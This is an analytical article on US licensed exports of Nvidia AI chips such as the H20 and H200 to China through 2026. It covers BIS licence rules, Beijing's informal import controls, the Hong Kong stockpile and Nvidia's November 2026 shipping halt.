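# Selling AI chips to China: can licensed exports serve strategic aims when Beijing controls demand?

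## AI chips, export licences and the aims of selling

The United States restricts sales of its most capable artificial intelligence chips to China. To export one, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls. Until recently, BIS refused these licences by default. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia, the dominant American designer of these chips, could sell an older model called the H200 to approved Chinese customers. But the Chinese government was steering its companies towards Chinese chips and let in only small numbers of H200s. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of the same generation to China. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported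 that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Supporters of licensed sales, which the Commerce Department approves under stated conditions, expect benefits that include revenue, Chinese reliance on American technology and a weaker Chinese chip industry. All of these depend on how many chips China buys, and Beijing has at least as much influence over that as Washington.

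### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying and adding them. An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of these calculations at once. During training, the developer builds the model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the weights, often on thousands of chips at the same time. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Both require compute, meaning total processing capacity, but they place different demands on a chip.

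Training is usually limited by raw processing speed. Inference is more often limited by memory, as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. The chip first processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one word-fragment at a time, and for each fragment it has to fetch the model's weights from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Reading all the weights once takes a tenth of a second at 1.4 terabytes a second, and about 0.03 seconds at 4.8 terabytes a second. The best AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked close to the processor, while cheaper cards use ordinary graphics memory (GDDR). Chinese firms have trouble making HBM.

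Those 140 gigabytes are also more than most single cards hold, so several chips have to share the model and keep exchanging intermediate results. The speed of the connection between them then limits performance. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* puts the ordinary connection inside a computer at around 64 gigabytes a second and Nvidia's own link, NVLink, at close to 900. A buyer who links many cards without NVLink gets steadily less out of each additional one. However, the Institute for Progress notes that smaller models and slower-paced services lose little.

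Developers write much of the world's AI code on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which runs on Nvidia chips. Moving that code to another maker's chips takes engineering time. According to the Institute for Progress, software from Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially across large clusters, so the practical gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's is wider than the specifications suggest.

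American rules condense much of this into one number, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,400. A known weakness of TPP is that it treats 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic as interchangeable. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation owes part of its score to 4-bit operations that, at the end of 2025, developers were not yet known to use at scale.

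The table below lists the chips that recur in the dispute. Most of the speeds and bandwidths come from the Institute for Progress; where it gives a total for an eight-chip server or a ratio to another chip, the table shows the single-chip equivalent. The memory figures for the two workstation cards come from Tom's Hardware's article on the 6000D and its *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* describes the two cards as similar in performance.

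| Chip | Speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | Memory | Position under US rules for China, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (Nvidia, Hopper generation) | 296 | HBM, above 1.4 TB/s | Needs a licence since April 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000D (Nvidia, Blackwell) | No official figure | GDDR, about 1.4 TB/s | Built to stay under US limits; since discontinued |
| RTX Pro 5500 (Nvidia) | Similar to the 6000D | 84 GB of GDDR7 | Unrestricted |
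| H200 (Nvidia, Hopper) | 1,979 | HBM, 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case licence since January 2026 |
| B30A (Nvidia, Blackwell) | About half a B300 | About half a B300 | Refused in November 2025 |
| B300 (Nvidia, Blackwell) | 4,500 | HBM, 8 TB/s | Barred |
| Ascend 910C (Huawei) | About 1,500 | About 3.2 TB/s | Chinese product; no US export involved |

The last column covers only American law, but Beijing has its own restrictions. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that Beijing told China's largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, including the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D.

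### Four years of rules

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first rule on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which it later expanded (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Nvidia has repeatedly designed products, including the H20, to fall below the controls' technical thresholds. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20 and any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth or interconnect performance, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025). TrendForce expected Nvidia to respond with a workstation card that used graphics memory instead of the HBM it had originally planned. The RTX Pro 6000D came out with a reported bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under a limit of 1,400.

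The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls again. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads it as bringing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself under control, which Chinese chipmakers also need. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). H20 sales resumed in the summer of 2025 in exchange for a 15% fee; cash.ch reported Nvidia's announcement in *Nvidia nimmt Verkauf von Grafikprozessorchips nach Peking wieder auf*. For the H200, the fee rose to 25%, a figure that JD Supra traces to Trump's statement of 8 December 2025.

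| Date | US measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues its first controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 25 October 2023 | BIS publishes additional controls on advanced chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 5 December 2024 | BIS publishes further controls, which reach HBM | Squire Patton Boggs |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
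| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | TrendForce |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces that its chip sales to China will resume | cash.ch |
| November 2025 | The administration decides against exports of the B30A | Institute for Progress |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee | JD Supra |
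| 15 January 2026 | The rule on case-by-case review takes effect | JD Supra |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access by Chinese companies to chips in data centres abroad | Morrison Foerster |

### The terms of the January 2026 rule

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) governs H200 sales. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it lists the H200 and AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, as examples. The B300 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 on 8-bit numbers and 54,000 on 4-bit ones.

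For chips under the two ceilings, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS and other agencies may still refuse an exporter who meets every condition. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A shipment to China from any other country still faces a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out, and so does a sale to the foreign branch of a Chinese company. Since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, each chip has to travel to the United States before it can go to China. This lets the US government collect its 25% through a tariff, which is separate from the BIS rule.

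The rule's preamble caps shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the product's shipments to American customers. Under the operative text, shipments of that product are measured in aggregate TPP, from the day it first shipped to commercial customers in the United States until the day of the licence application. The cap is therefore cumulative, so it rises as American customers buy more of the chip and nearly stops rising once they have moved on to something newer. It applies to each product separately and does not limit China's total imports of AI chips. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States.

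Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' performance matches the specifications in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and hold no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may test a sample of each batch if it picks the sample itself.

The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the site's physical security and submit the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers. These "know your customer" checks matter because a Chinese cloud company can rent out its H200s instead of using them itself. The application must therefore list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud provider must also promise not to share the weights of models trained on the chips with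 anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. It is unclear how BIS would verify any of this inside China. The rule allows it to use "any methods it deems appropriate", but much of the evidence will come from the buyer.

### Four parties who can stop a sale

An export licence permits a sale but does not require one. Before an H200 can run in a Chinese data centre, the US government has to approve the export, Nvidia has to make and ship the chip, a Chinese company has to want it at the price, and the Chinese state has to let it in. The number of chips that arrive cannot exceed the smallest of the numbers licensed, supplied, ordered and admitted. Each of the four parties has held back sales since 2025, although one of the cases is unclear.

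Washington's refusals are the best documented. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* summarises licence records that a House committee released in November 2026. BIS approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in all. It approved everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD had requested, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba had requested. The records cover only approvals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

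Nvidia's halt in November 2026 shows that the seller can stop too, though the company gave no reason and Beijing's obstruction may well have contributed. The RTX Pro 5500 is a clearer example of the seller limiting supply, because no American export limit applies to it. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million of these cards, according to two of the sources in The Indian Express, and Nvidia told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that about 1% would arrive over the next few months. Nvidia has a limited share of TSMC's capacity, and from 2027 it is expected to use much of that share for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

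Commercial reluctance and official pressure are hard to separate in Chinese companies' decisions about Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. When Nvidia launched the chip in 2025, some large Chinese firms declined to order it because they found it expensive for what it did and hoped Washington would soon allow something better. But Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several companies had intended to buy tens of thousands before the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered them to cancel. The later rush for the similar 5500 suggests that companies become less reluctant once they stop expecting a better offer.

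The Chinese state was the main limit on H200 sales to China for most of 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the mainland came in August, under Beijing's own case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips, at least 600,000 had been supplied as far as Hong Kong, and buyers had ordered more than a million, if Alibaba's request is any guide, but Beijing had admitted perhaps some tens of thousands. As long as Beijing admits fewer chips than Washington licenses, Washington can double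 its approvals without increasing deliveries.

### Five aims, and what would count as success

Revenue is the simplest aim. American companies earn money from Chinese customers, and the US government takes a quarter of the proceeds. Sales to China meet this aim if they bring in more than the same chips, or the same factory capacity, would have earned from other buyers.

The second aim is dependence on American technology. Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips and CUDA accumulate code and habits that would be hard to move, which economists call lock-in. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) recounts that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that sales have this effect. Kessler gave an official version of the argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the January rule, saying that H200 sales "will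 strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The aim is met only if Chinese developers stay with American chips when a usable Chinese alternative is available, or would suffer real damage if supply stopped, so high sales figures alone do not show success.

Sales might also weaken Chinese chipmakers. When a customer buys from Nvidia, Huawei may lose the order, along with the income and customer experience that would have improved its next chip. This reduction in Chinese chipmakers' sales or investment is called displacement. Measuring it requires comparing actual sales and investment with what they would have been without imports, which nobody can observe directly. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued the opposite in January 2026, writing that selling chips would boost the Chinese industry, according to The Korea Times.

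Preserving the compute gap is a different kind of aim because it is a reason to limit sales. The gap is the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute, measured either as the amount added in a year or as the total. A wide gap lets American companies train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. There is no agreed target ratio. The January rule refers to ensuring that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States, a standard that any ratio above one would meet. The Institute for Progress wants the ratio to be as large as possible, and estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much compute as China in 2026.

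The last aim is to win concessions from Beijing on other matters, which Washington pursues by offering access to chips or threatening to withdraw it. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, describes export control under Trump as "an executive bargaining chip" and reports on bills that would let Congress block licences. Success would mean that Beijing did something it would not have done without the offer or threat. A meeting between presidents followed by a licence, which is roughly what happened in late 2025, is weak evidence of success.

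### Why the aims conflict

Keeping China dependent on American chips and displacing Chinese chipmakers both require large sales. A few thousand H200s will not keep a country's programmers on CUDA or take a noticeable share of Huawei's orders. But sales must stay small to maintain a wide gap in computing power between the US and China. How much these aims conflict depends on whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them.

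Let $R_0$ be the compute gap in a year without sales. Let $s$ be the share of China's newly added compute that comes from imported chips, and let $d$ be the amount of Chinese-made compute that each imported unit displaces. If American supply is unaffected, the gap with sales is

$$R = R_0\,[\,1-(1-d)\,s\,].$$

If $R_0 = 30$, a round number within the Institute for Progress' range, and imports make up three quarters of China's new compute, the gap falls to 7.5 when imports displace no Chinese units ($d=0$). It falls to about 19 when each imported unit displaces half a Chinese one ($d=0.5$). It stays at 30 only when each imported unit displaces a full Chinese one ($d=1$), in which case China gains no compute from the trade.

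So the case for large sales depends heavily on $d$. The Institute for Progress argues that $d$ is close to zero, because Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand and Beijing guarantees buyers for those they do make. Someone who shares Huang's view could answer that the displacement that matters is in investment and appears years later, as factories that Chinese firms did not build. That may be right, but China can use the imported chips immediately, so the United States still gives up some of its lead now for a later benefit that may not arrive.

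American officials seem to have tried to solve this problem by limiting the quality of the chips sold to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a view in Washington that selling the H200 while holding back Blackwell and Rubin could slow China's push for self-sufficiency without giving away the American lead. But a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese laboratory could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money. Holding back the best chips therefore protects the American lead only if sales of older ones are limited too, and those sales may then be too small to create dependence or displace competitors.

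The 50% cap in the January rule is meant to keep sales at an intermediate level, but Washington can only limit how many H200s China may buy and cannot require it to buy a minimum number.

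## How Beijing controls what Chinese companies buy

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pay for their own chips, but officials in Beijing decide how many of Nvidia's they may bring into the country. This is buyer control of demand, a government's power to decide how many foreign chips its companies may buy, whatever the companies want. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a broader Chinese practice of restricting foreign firms' access to the market as domestic firms become more capable. Beijing has restricted foreign AI chips while many Chinese companies still want them.

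### Why low sales need not mean low demand

Low imports of a chip can mean that a government is holding companies back or that companies do not want the chip at its price. If they do not want it at that price, a discount would raise sales, and anyone with spare chips would have to sell them cheaply. Companies that lack permission to import cannot respond to a discount, and the few chips that get in become more expensive. Companies in China seem to want the H200 and be unable to get it, since its unofficial price there rose steeply in the year to October 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report. American licensing limits would also push up that price, so the rise is evidence of unmet demand but does not show who is causing the shortage.

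Chinese companies have ordered several Nvidia products and then dropped the orders when officials intervened. This is close to the opposite of a boycott, in which the buyers themselves refuse.

Beijing has given particular companies private instructions about the H200 rather than imposing a formal import ban. It can change these instructions without announcing anything, whereas a ban is a published rule that applies to everyone from a stated date and that other governments can challenge at the World Trade Organization. Beijing also seems to want the chips to remain on offer. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Chinese officials warned Washington against adding restrictions on chip exports in November 2026, while H200s were piling up outside the mainland.

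A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, who can push the price down by buying less. Suppose that 100,000 chips cost $27,000 each and that 110,000 would cost $28,000 each. The extra 10,000 chips would raise the total bill from $2.7 billion to $3.08 billion, or $38,000 per extra chip, so a single buyer would stop at 100,000 unless the extra chips were worth that much to it. China's government could in principle bargain like this for its companies, but there is no sign that its officials have asked Nvidia for a discount. They have asked companies whether they need the chips and whether Chinese ones would do.

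Since Beijing gives its permissions to individual companies, the rule that deliveries cannot exceed the smallest of four numbers applies to each company separately. For company $i$, let $D_i$ be the number of chips it wants at the going price, $L_i$ the number Washington has licensed for it, $S_i$ the number Nvidia will supply and $B_i$ the number Beijing will let it import. Total deliveries are then

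$$Q=\sum_i \min(D_i,\,L_i,\,S_i,\,B_i).$$

The number of chips that arrive can be well below any of the national totals, because one company cannot use another's licence or import permission. Suppose Washington licenses 75,000 chips for company A and none for company B, while Beijing allows A to import 10,000 and B 50,000. Licences total 75,000 and import permissions 60,000, but only 10,000 chips arrive.

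Beijing's control matters for a company only when $B_i$ is the smallest of the four. Demand, $D_i$, is hard to observe because orders may overstate or understate it. A company that expects rationing has a reason to ask for more than it needs, while one that is nervous about its regulator may not order at all.

### The instruments, from the first warning to the data centre

Beijing can discourage purchases by questioning the seller. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, meaning hidden functions that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off. The regulator pointed to proposals in the US Congress to require location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Such a summons does not ban the chip, but the seller cannot easily dispel the suspicion,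 because it is very hard to prove that a chip has no hidden functions. If something goes wrong, a Chinese purchasing manager who bought the chip after the summons cannot claim that the company had no warning.

Officials also give buyers informal guidance. In August 2025 they asked large companies why they were buying H20s when Chinese chips were available, and discouraged them from using H20s, especially in government work, according to Bloomberg and Reuters. Such guidance is unpublished, and a company that ignores it may not be breaking any law. But the company will need approvals from the same officials later. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, also approves generative AI services before they open to the public.

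An order to cancel is more direct. It applies to purchases a company has already decided to make, so it leaves less doubt about what the company wanted.

If a buyer and a seller go ahead anyway, customs officers can stop the goods. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so chips can land there without having cleared mainland customs. Customs blocks have extended beyond data-centre products to a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2, according to The Next Web. But three of Reuters' sources for the CNA report said that small quantities of H200s had still entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

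Beijing also restricts which chips data centres can install. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Nvidia cannot sell to customers covered by this rule, even if they have an import permit.

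Beijing has controlled purchases of the H200 mainly by approving them individually. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on the Financial Times. In effect, each company has a quota. The NDRC does not have to commit to a total, so it can allow some chips in, watch how fast Chinese production grows, and then decide on the next purchase.

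Officials can also specify what approved chips are for. In July 2026 they told companies that the H200s were for training and that they should prefer Chinese chips for inference. This is hard to enforce because the same H200 can train a model one week and answer users' requests the next. Officials rely largely on what companies tell them, much as BIS does when it asks about military use.

Beijing has also considered requiring companies to buy a certain number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to a December 2025 Reuters report. If companies had to buy $k$ Chinese chips for each imported one, and Chinese factories had $C$ chips to sell, imports could not exceed $C/k$. With invented figures of 800,000 Chinese chips and a ratio of four to one, the ceiling would be 200,000. Imports would then bring Chinese chipmakers some additional orders, instead of only taking orders away. Beijing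 has not announced a ratio, so this remains a proposal.

Competition law puts pressure on Nvidia without stopping any shipments. In 2020 China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on conditions that included continuing to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. On 15 September 2025 the regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia violated the antimonopoly law, and that it would investigate further. The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales. The case is awkward for Nvidia because American law forbids it to sell many of its products to the customers it promised to supply.

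### The H20, July to September 2025

In mid-July 2025, Washington told Nvidia that it would again license exports of the H20, which it had restricted in April. Nvidia expected to sell many of the chips, and Reuters reported that it had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC to add to its existing stock. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia. Chinese authorities questioned buyers in August, the same week that Trump confirmed the 15% fee. By late August, Nvidia had asked some of its suppliers to pause work on the chip, and in September Chinese regulators told the largest companies to stop buying it.

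Nvidia later reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025. It attributed the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China, and both explanations are plausible. Chinese companies had bought H20s in large numbers before April, so they could evidently use them. But Huawei's Ascend 910C is about five times as fast as the H20 on 8-bit arithmetic, so a company that could get enough 910Cs and run its software on them had less need of the H20. Beijing probably prevented most of the missing sales, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

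### The RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025

Beijing's role is easier to see with the RTX Pro 6000D, which needed no American licence, so Washington did not decide which companies could buy it.

The companies that wanted the card had begun testing it in servers. In mid-September, the Cyberspace Administration told them to stop the tests and cancel their orders. This cut their purchases from tens of thousands of cards to roughly zero, but made no difference to firms that had already turned the card down as poor value.

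With the H20, officials had mostly raised doubts and asked for justifications. This time they gave an instruction, about seven weeks after the first summons. But Chinese companies have since placed very large orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a similar card that is also below the American limits, so Beijing's position on one card does not reliably predict its position on the next.

### The H200, December 2025 to November 2026

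In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Reuters reported that by the end of the month Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for delivery in 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had around 700,000 in stock. At that price, the orders were worth more than $54 billion.

In mid-January, as the American rule took effect, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless they had to. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s for a few large companies. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but despite Beijing's January approval, none had received a delivery, according to Shepardson and Freifeld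 at Reuters.

Beijing's position softened in the summer. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* on 9 July that Beijing was ready to allow limited purchases, which analysts described as temporary relief for a training bottleneck rather than a retreat from self-sufficiency. Officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a tenth of what companies had ordered in December.

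ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. Their American licences covered far more, but Tom's Hardware and James report that Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance to stay off the mainland and directed the buyers to Hong Kong. This was probably impractical. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts before counting cooling, networking or the rest of the server, and Hong Kong does not have that much power available for data centres.

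By early November the Hong Kong stock stood at about 600,000, and Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes.

### Separating Washington's delays from Beijing's

Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Beijing's blockade, which Tom's Hardware blames for the drop, was only part of the cause. American rules had already removed most of Nvidia's chips from the market, and Washington was slow to license the H200.

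As of 11 May 2026, five months after Trump's announcement, BIS had approved 21 of 54 licence applications, returned nine without a decision and refused one, according to *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), a Russian-language article on the licence records that the House committee released. The other 23 were still under review. Nvidia says the whole process took more than half a year, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

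Some of the largest applications were for chips that would not have entered China. In five applications, Nvidia asked to send more than 1.1 million chips to units of ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all five. If the total of 3.4 million chips requested includes these, about 2.3 million were meant for China itself. That is close to the figure Reuters had reported for orders in December, although the licence records also cover AMD.

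| Period | Washington | Beijing | H200s reaching the mainland under licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Has announced sales but issued no rule | Considers limits | None |
| Mid-January to spring 2026 | Reviews applications | Customs blocks entry | None |
| May to mid-July 2026 | Has licensed about ten firms and adds more | Lets almost nothing through | Very few, by Kessler's account in mid-July |
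| Mid-July to August 2026 | Licences in place | Offers limited purchases for training | First sizeable deliveries, about 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Licences in place | Approves purchases one by one | About 10,000 each for several firms |

From January until the spring, either government could have kept deliveries near zero by itself. Chinese customs would have turned the chips away even if BIS had approved every application on the first day, and few companies would have had a licence to use even if Beijing had opened the border. It therefore makes little sense to attribute some months of the delay to one government and the rest to the other.

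The situation is clearer after May, when the firms with licences were waiting mainly for Beijing. Each shipment also had to pass through the United States for testing and tariff payment, which must have taken some weeks. Washington kept approving buyers. Shepardson and Freifeld report that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms were among the latest to get permission in mid-July, when hardly any firm had used a licence.

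BIS licensed 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, but about 10,000 arrived because of Beijing's control. Both governments limited Alibaba's purchases, and the company wanted several hundred thousand more chips than BIS would approve. Washington alone refused chips for ByteDance's planned data centres in Malaysia.

### How many chips got through

The licence total of nearly 880,000 chips overstates the number of H200s, because it includes AMD's MI325X. Mathur's partial breakdown of the approvals, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, shows that ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi each had permission for about 75,000 AMD chips, or 225,000 in all. At most about 655,000 of the licensed chips were therefore H200s. Some reports give Tencent 150,000 chips and others 75,000 because the larger figure combines both makers.

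Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At $27,000 per chip, the price from the previous December, that is about 89,000 H200s. The estimate is rough because companies may have paid more or less since then. At $24,000 it would be 100,000 chips, and at $30,000 it would be 80,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that the revenue covers every licensed Hopper product, so any H20 sales would lower the number of H200s.

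Nvidia sold less to China in the previous quarter. Eastland and Ford put those sales below 1% of its data-centre revenue, and the later quarter's $2.4 billion at 2.2%. Data-centre revenue in the later quarter was therefore about $109 billion. If it was no higher in the earlier quarter, sales to China in that quarter were at most $1.1 billion, or 40,000 chips. Nvidia is very unlikely to have sold China more than about 130,000 chips across the two quarters.

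But the chips that Nvidia sold had not necessarily reached the mainland. Reuters' source said "several" companies had about 10,000 chips each. If "several" means three to six, 30,000 to 60,000 chips had arrived by November, plus an unknown but reportedly small number through intermediaries. This is the best available estimate, and it equals 5% to 9% of the H200s that Washington had licensed by May. The other chips Nvidia had sold may have been in Hong Kong or on their way.

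| What is being counted | H200s | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for 2026, as of December 2025 | More than 2,000,000 | Reuters |
| US licences by May 2026 | At most about 655,000 | All approvals minus AMD's three largest known ones |
| Beijing's reported limit, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | The Information, cited by Reuters |
| Sales, August to October 2026 | About 89,000 | $2.4 billion at $27,000 each |
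| On the mainland by early November 2026 | 30,000 to 60,000 | About 10,000 each for three to six companies |
| In Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 | Two people who spoke to Reuters |

### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong?

At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion. That is nearly seven times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of these chips as licensed sales to China. Reuters does not name their owner.

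Nvidia itself is the most likely holder of the chips. The Financial Times reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. This could well be the same stock a few months earlier. If Nvidia had not yet sold the chips, that would explain the revenue figures.

This explanation has difficulties, though. American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so each chip needed a licence to go there. The licensed route also passes through the United States, where the 25% tariff applies. On $16 billion of chips, the tariff could come to $4 billion, a great deal to pay on goods that no customer has taken. Quaggin also reported that Kessler told Congress in mid-July that only a very small quantity had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. If he was right, nearly all of the 600,000 chips arrived in about the next sixteen weeks,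 at close to 40,000 a week.

Alternatively, Chinese companies or server makers may own the chips, which would fit Beijing's instruction to keep most of each allowance in Hong Kong. But Nvidia should then have reported far more revenue from China, unless it recorded sales to intermediaries under another heading or waited to record them until the final customer took delivery. Reuters' estimate could also be too high, since it relies on two people. Nvidia has not said anything that would resolve the conflict between the reports.

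The stockpile would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's resolve if Chinese companies own the chips, because Beijing would then be keeping its own developers from using some $16 billion of equipment they have already bought. If Nvidia owns the chips, it bears the cost of Beijing's refusal and could try to sell them elsewhere.

### Nvidia's halt of 17 November

When Kress announced the halt, she also told analysts that Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper sales to China. A company could reasonably leave such sales out of its forecast when an agency in Beijing approves purchases one at a time, but ending shipments is a bigger step. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she did not say why Nvidia had stopped shipping or whether the halt was permanent.

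Beijing's restrictions are one likely reason. With 600,000 chips already waiting in Hong Kong, sending more would only have added to them. Nvidia also had little to lose, because the $2.4 billion was a small part of its revenue.

The other explanation for Nvidia's decision is American politics. Huang, who had argued for these exports more loudly than anyone, had left Nvidia the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes heightened scrutiny of the company's sales to China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* quotes the committee's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that the next chief executive would have to navigate national security concerns "very carefully". The day before Nvidia's announcement,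 BIS had announced its rule on remote access, which does not itself prohibit H200 sales to the mainland but made the direction of American policy fairly clear.

The timing suggests that American politics triggered the halt. Beijing had obstructed imports since January, but Nvidia had not announced a stop, and Beijing had recently begun to admit some chips. The changes at Nvidia and the new American rule all came within about a week of the halt. This is an inference from the dates, and Nvidia may have had commercial reasons that it has not disclosed.

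After the House committee released the licence records, Nvidia repeated on 19 November that it had stopped shipping. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen the same day, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. By 20 November nobody had announced a resumption or explained the halt.

For now, $S_i$, the number of H200s that Nvidia will supply, is zero for every Chinese company. Even if Beijing approved the whole Hong Kong stock, the chips would cross the border only if Nvidia agreed to supply them or someone other than Nvidia already owned them.

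## Why a buyer that expects to be cut off buys less

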